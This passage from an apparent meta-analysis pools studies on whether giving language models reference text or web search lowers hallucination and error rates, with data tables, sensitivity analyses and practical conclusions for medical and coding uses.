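| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 14 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 18 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.02 |

DeepSeek enters the analysis under the first rule. Its effects are the largest in the collection, and they depend heavily on the judge. In an earlier round, which used a different set of answers, human experts found hallucinations in only 4% of DeepSeek's unaided responses, while the judge found them in 26%. In the later round, the overall rates were similar, at 16.5% for the experts and 18.2% for the judge. But the experts could tell which answers used the guideline 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers had removed the citations, so their ratings were not blind and their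 agreement with the judge can't show that it was unbiased.

Retrieval also shortened the answers from 484 words to 264 on average, so each answer had fewer chances to contain an error. Adjusting for length still gave an odds ratio of 0.06 across the five models.

Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, tested four models with retrieval on 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowing of the carotid artery. GPT-4o-mini was the only model they also tested without retrieval, so it provides the only comparison. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written each answer, marked 28 of its answers wrong without retrieval and 13 with it. "Wrong" included answers that missed the question or left out something critical, so these counts measure error rather than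 hallucination. In 10 of the 13 answers marked wrong with retrieval, the search had failed to find the relevant passage.

The fourth comparison comes from *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025), which put 62 questions about cancer to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in Japanese. It tested each model from memory, with Google results and with the website of Japan's National Cancer Center. From memory, GPT-4 answered all 62 questions and hallucinated in 23 answers. It answered 30 questions with Google, hallucinating in 8, and 22 with the cancer website, hallucinating in none. The second rule therefore selects Google.

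GPT-4's hallucination rate with Google is 13% over all 62 questions. The abstract reports 6%, which covers only the 31 questions that the cancer website could answer. A reviewer who used the abstract's figure would overstate the effect.

The first general-domain test comes from *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose current version reports runs from August 2026. Four models answered 783 factual questions with and without their built-in web search. The questions were about events from before the models' training ended. When search was available, each model chose whether to use it.

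Only Claude Haiku 4.5's figures are consistent across the tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 602 questions and had answered 230 of those correctly without search. Even if it had also answered all 181 questions it didn't search on correctly, its accuracy without search would have been 52%, but the paper gives 73%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini have similar discrepancies. Haiku's errors fell from 459 to 198, although any abstentions count as errors because the tables divide answers only into correct and incorrect.

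The last comparison is from HalluHard. In three of its four fields, Fan and colleagues judged up to 1,500 claims per run but do not give the number for the runs with search. The fourth field, coding, has a fixed total of 600 responses, so its counts can be recovered. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lower baseline rate of the two models tested with search. With search, the number of its responses containing a hallucination rose from 154 to 174, and 13 of the 20 extra responses were in the programming language Elixir.

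### Studies left out

Some studies lack a usable count of wrong answers. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), models without search often abstained on questions beyond their knowledge, so a low accuracy score does not mean they gave many wrong answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports average changes across models. Search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%, a harm that an analysis limited to answerable questions would miss.

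*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports accuracies for French trivia in a table that doesn't include counts. Search raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.47 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B, which correspond to odds ratios for error of 0.61 and 0.24. A full review would reconstruct the counts from the test set's size and include one of these results.

The outcome was unsuitable in three medical studies:

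- *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* checked only the answers written with retrieval for hallucinations, so it has no baseline rate.
- *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* gives average severity scores, which fell from 2.3 to 1.4. Converting them gives an odds ratio of about 0.27, but the conversion assumes equal spread in both runs, and the standard deviation fell from 1.64 to 0.70.
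- *A Knowledge-Enhanced Platform (MetaSepsisKnowHub) for Retrieval Augmented Generation–Based Sepsis Heterogeneity* counts hallucinations by type without the number of answers in the same table, and labels two different sets of results "GPT-4o baseline".

*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes more studies, some favourable to retrieval and one unfavourable, but doesn't give the counts needed to include them here. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, a large biomedical experiment, measured benchmark scores rather than hallucinations. Leaving out its small effects and other unfavourable results could bias the average in favour of retrieval.

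### The data and the pooled result

The table contains everything needed to repeat the calculation. The standard errors use the formula for independent runs, and the last column gives each study's weight in the random-effects average.

| Study and model | Errors without text | Errors with text | Total per run | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 42 | 10 | 213 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 17.5% |
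| Vollmer and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 1 | 50 | −2.85 | 1.06 | 7.4% |
| Vach and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 85 | −1.00 | 0.38 | 17.3% |
| Nishisako and colleagues, GPT-4 | 23 | 8 | 62 | −1.38 | 0.46 | 15.8% |
| Kale, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 459 | 198 | 783 | −1.43 | 0.11 | 21.1% |
| Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 154 | 174 | 600 | +0.17 | 0.13 | 20.9% |

With REML and the modified Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman correction, the results are:

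| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled odds ratio | 0.32 |
| Corrected 95% interval | 0.13 to 0.80 |
| Uncorrected 95% interval | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| Q, with 5 degrees of freedom | 99.0 |
| I-squared | 95% |
| Tau (95% interval) | 0.77 (0.40 to 2.3) |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.03 to 3.3 |

On average, reference text cut the odds of an error by about two-thirds. If a model starts with errors in 40% of its answers, an odds ratio of 0.32 lowers the rate to about 18%. But for a new model and task with the same starting rate, the prediction interval runs from 2% to 69%, which includes both near-elimination of errors and a large increase in them.

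The common-effect model gives an odds ratio of 0.43, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.50. The two largest studies, Kale's and HalluHard, together have 88% of the weight, and their results conflict on whether search helps at all. The narrow interval does not reflect this conflict.

The six standard errors do not account for the pairing in the prescription study or the grouping of HalluHard's coding responses into conversations. The pooled odds ratio changes by less than 0.01 when both are taken into account, because tau is much larger than the standard error of either result.

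### Repeating the analysis on parts of the data

The next table shows the results when the calculation includes only the four studies that labelled hallucinations, when it separates the medical and non-medical studies, and when it leaves out each study in turn.

| Studies included | Number | Pooled odds ratio | Corrected 95% interval | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 0.32 | 0.13–0.80 | 0.77 |
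| Hallucination labels only | 4 | 0.30 | 0.05–1.98 | 1.06 |
| Medical only | 4 | 0.25 | 0.12–0.52 | 0 |
| Medical removed | 2 | 0.53 | 0.00002–14,000 | 1.12 |
| Without Liu and colleagues | 5 | 0.34 | 0.10–1.13 | 0.82 |
| Without Vollmer and colleagues | 5 | 0.36 | 0.14–0.97 | 0.72 |
| Without Vach and colleagues | 5 | 0.30 | 0.09–1.02 | 0.88 |
| Without Nishisako and colleagues | 5 | 0.32 | 0.10–1.09 | 0.86 |
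| Without Kale | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10–1.15 | 0.87 |
| Without Fan and colleagues | 5 | 0.24 | 0.18–0.32 | 0 |

Restricting the analysis to labelled hallucinations barely changes the average but makes it much less certain. The interval now includes 1, mainly because only four studies remain and their results are inconsistent. The evidence about hallucination specifically is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

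Removing the medical studies leaves only two conflicting results, which provide almost no information about the average. The uncorrected interval, 0.11 to 2.5, looks more usable, but it treats tau as known.

Removing HalluHard changes the results more than removing any other study. The estimated tau falls from 0.77 to zero, and the prediction interval shrinks to 0.18–0.33. But five studies, three of them with fewer than 100 questions per run, are too few to prove that the effect is constant, and the 95% interval for tau without HalluHard runs from 0 to about 1.8.

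The four medical studies also show no detectable variation, but this doesn't show that medicine explains the difference, because Kale's general-knowledge result (odds ratio 0.24) is close to the medical average. HalluHard's coding test differs from the other five in its task and in its unit of scoring, since one invented function makes the whole response count as a hallucination. One study isn't enough to tell whether the task or the scoring explains its different result.

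### The choice that mattered most

HalluHard contains eight comparisons of web search, and the analysis uses only one. Written as odds ratios, they differ enormously:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Research questions | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Medical guidelines | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Coding | 1.18 | 0.40 |

The logarithms of these eight ratios have a standard deviation of 1.06, compared with a tau of 0.77 across the six studies. Results from one team and one benchmark therefore vary at least as much as results from six teams.

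Part of the variation comes from which errors search can fix. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources matters. GPT-5.2 found research papers more often, and the models could not open PDFs from the search links.

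The next table shows how the pooled result changes under other reasonable choices. All rows keep the other five studies.

| Change to the analysis | Pooled odds ratio | Corrected 95% interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.13–0.80 | 0.03–3.3 |
| HalluHard coding: GPT-5.2 instead of Claude | 0.28 | 0.19–0.42 | 0.13–0.62 |
| HalluHard: Claude on research questions instead of coding | 0.18 | 0.09–0.36 | 0.03–1.0 |
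| Vach and colleagues: count "inaccurate" answers as errors | 0.28 | 0.11–0.72 | 0.02–3.3 |
| Nishisako and colleagues: cancer website instead of Google | 0.25 | 0.06–0.97 | 0.01–6.0 |
| Nishisako and colleagues: divide by answered questions only | 0.36 | 0.14–0.94 | 0.03–3.9 |

The research row assumes 1,000 judged claims in each run because the paper does not give the number of claims judged in the run with search. The cancer-website row adds one half to each of that study's four counts because GPT-4 made no errors with the website.

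The choice of model from HalluHard changes the practical conclusion. GPT-5.2's coding responses containing a hallucination fell from about 193 to 95. With that result, the whole prediction interval lies below 1, and reference text appears to help with nearly every similar task. If Claude's result is used instead, harm on a new task remains quite plausible. Both are strong models from late 2025, and the same team tested them on the same questions. A rule that used the newest model would have selected GPT-5.2 and produced the more optimistic answer.

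Other choices change individual studies' results more than the pooled result. GPT-4 hallucinated on 8 of the 30 questions it answered with Google. Dividing by answered questions raises that study's odds ratio from 0.25 to 0.62, so most of its apparent benefit came from refusals. The pooled odds ratio moves only to 0.36 because the study has about a sixth of the weight. Choosing any of the other four models from the oral cancer study also has a limited effect, giving a pooled odds ratio between 0.26 and 0.32.

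### Outcomes missing from the papers

Six comparisons are too few for Egger's test. The table lists outcomes that the researchers measured or could have calculated from their runs but did not report in full.

| Study | Missing or incomplete outcome | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Accuracy of the model without the inserts | The inserts' effect on correct reviews is unknown |
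| Vollmer and colleagues | Experts' hallucination labels for each run in the later round | Readers can't compare the judge's effect with the experts' |
| Vach and colleagues | Question-by-question results with and without retrieval | The paired standard error needs them |
| Nishisako and colleagues | A table of correct and unclear answers for each chatbot | Fewer errors may come with fewer correct answers |
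| Kale | Abstentions, separate from wrong answers | Some of the fall in errors may be a fall in abstentions |
| Fan and colleagues | Number of claims judged with search, and abstentions | Three of the four fields lack an exact standard error |

These gaps prevent a second meta-analysis of correct answers, which would show how much of the benefit comes from refusals. They are not evidence that anyone hid an unfavourable result, and a full review could calculate the missing comparison from the ratings that Vollmer and colleagues have released. Vach and colleagues do give the full breakdown. Correct answers in their study rose from 17 to 49 of 85 while wrong ones fell, so retrieval supplied useful knowledge there.

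The studies left out are a larger concern. Suppose two more comparisons had found no effect, each with a standard error of 0.10. The pooled odds ratio would rise from 0.32 to 0.44, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.95. There would still be an average benefit, but the interval would only narrowly exclude 1.

### What a user could conclude

A hospital that wants a model to answer questions from its own guidelines has good reason to give the model the text. Models did much better with the text in all four medical comparisons, and the two German guideline studies tested a similar use. The hospital should still check that the search finds the right passage, since failed searches caused most of the remaining wrong answers in the stroke and carotid study.

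A software company deciding whether to turn on web search for a coding assistant can't rely on the pooled odds ratio of 0.32, because the only coding evidence here is from HalluHard, where search helped one model substantially and did not help the other. The company would learn more by testing its model on a few hundred of its own tasks, with and without search.

All six models in the main analysis date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the benefit for the strongest current models remains uncertain. For newer models, it is safest to treat the result as a reason to test retrieval, which the prediction interval suggests could help or hurt.
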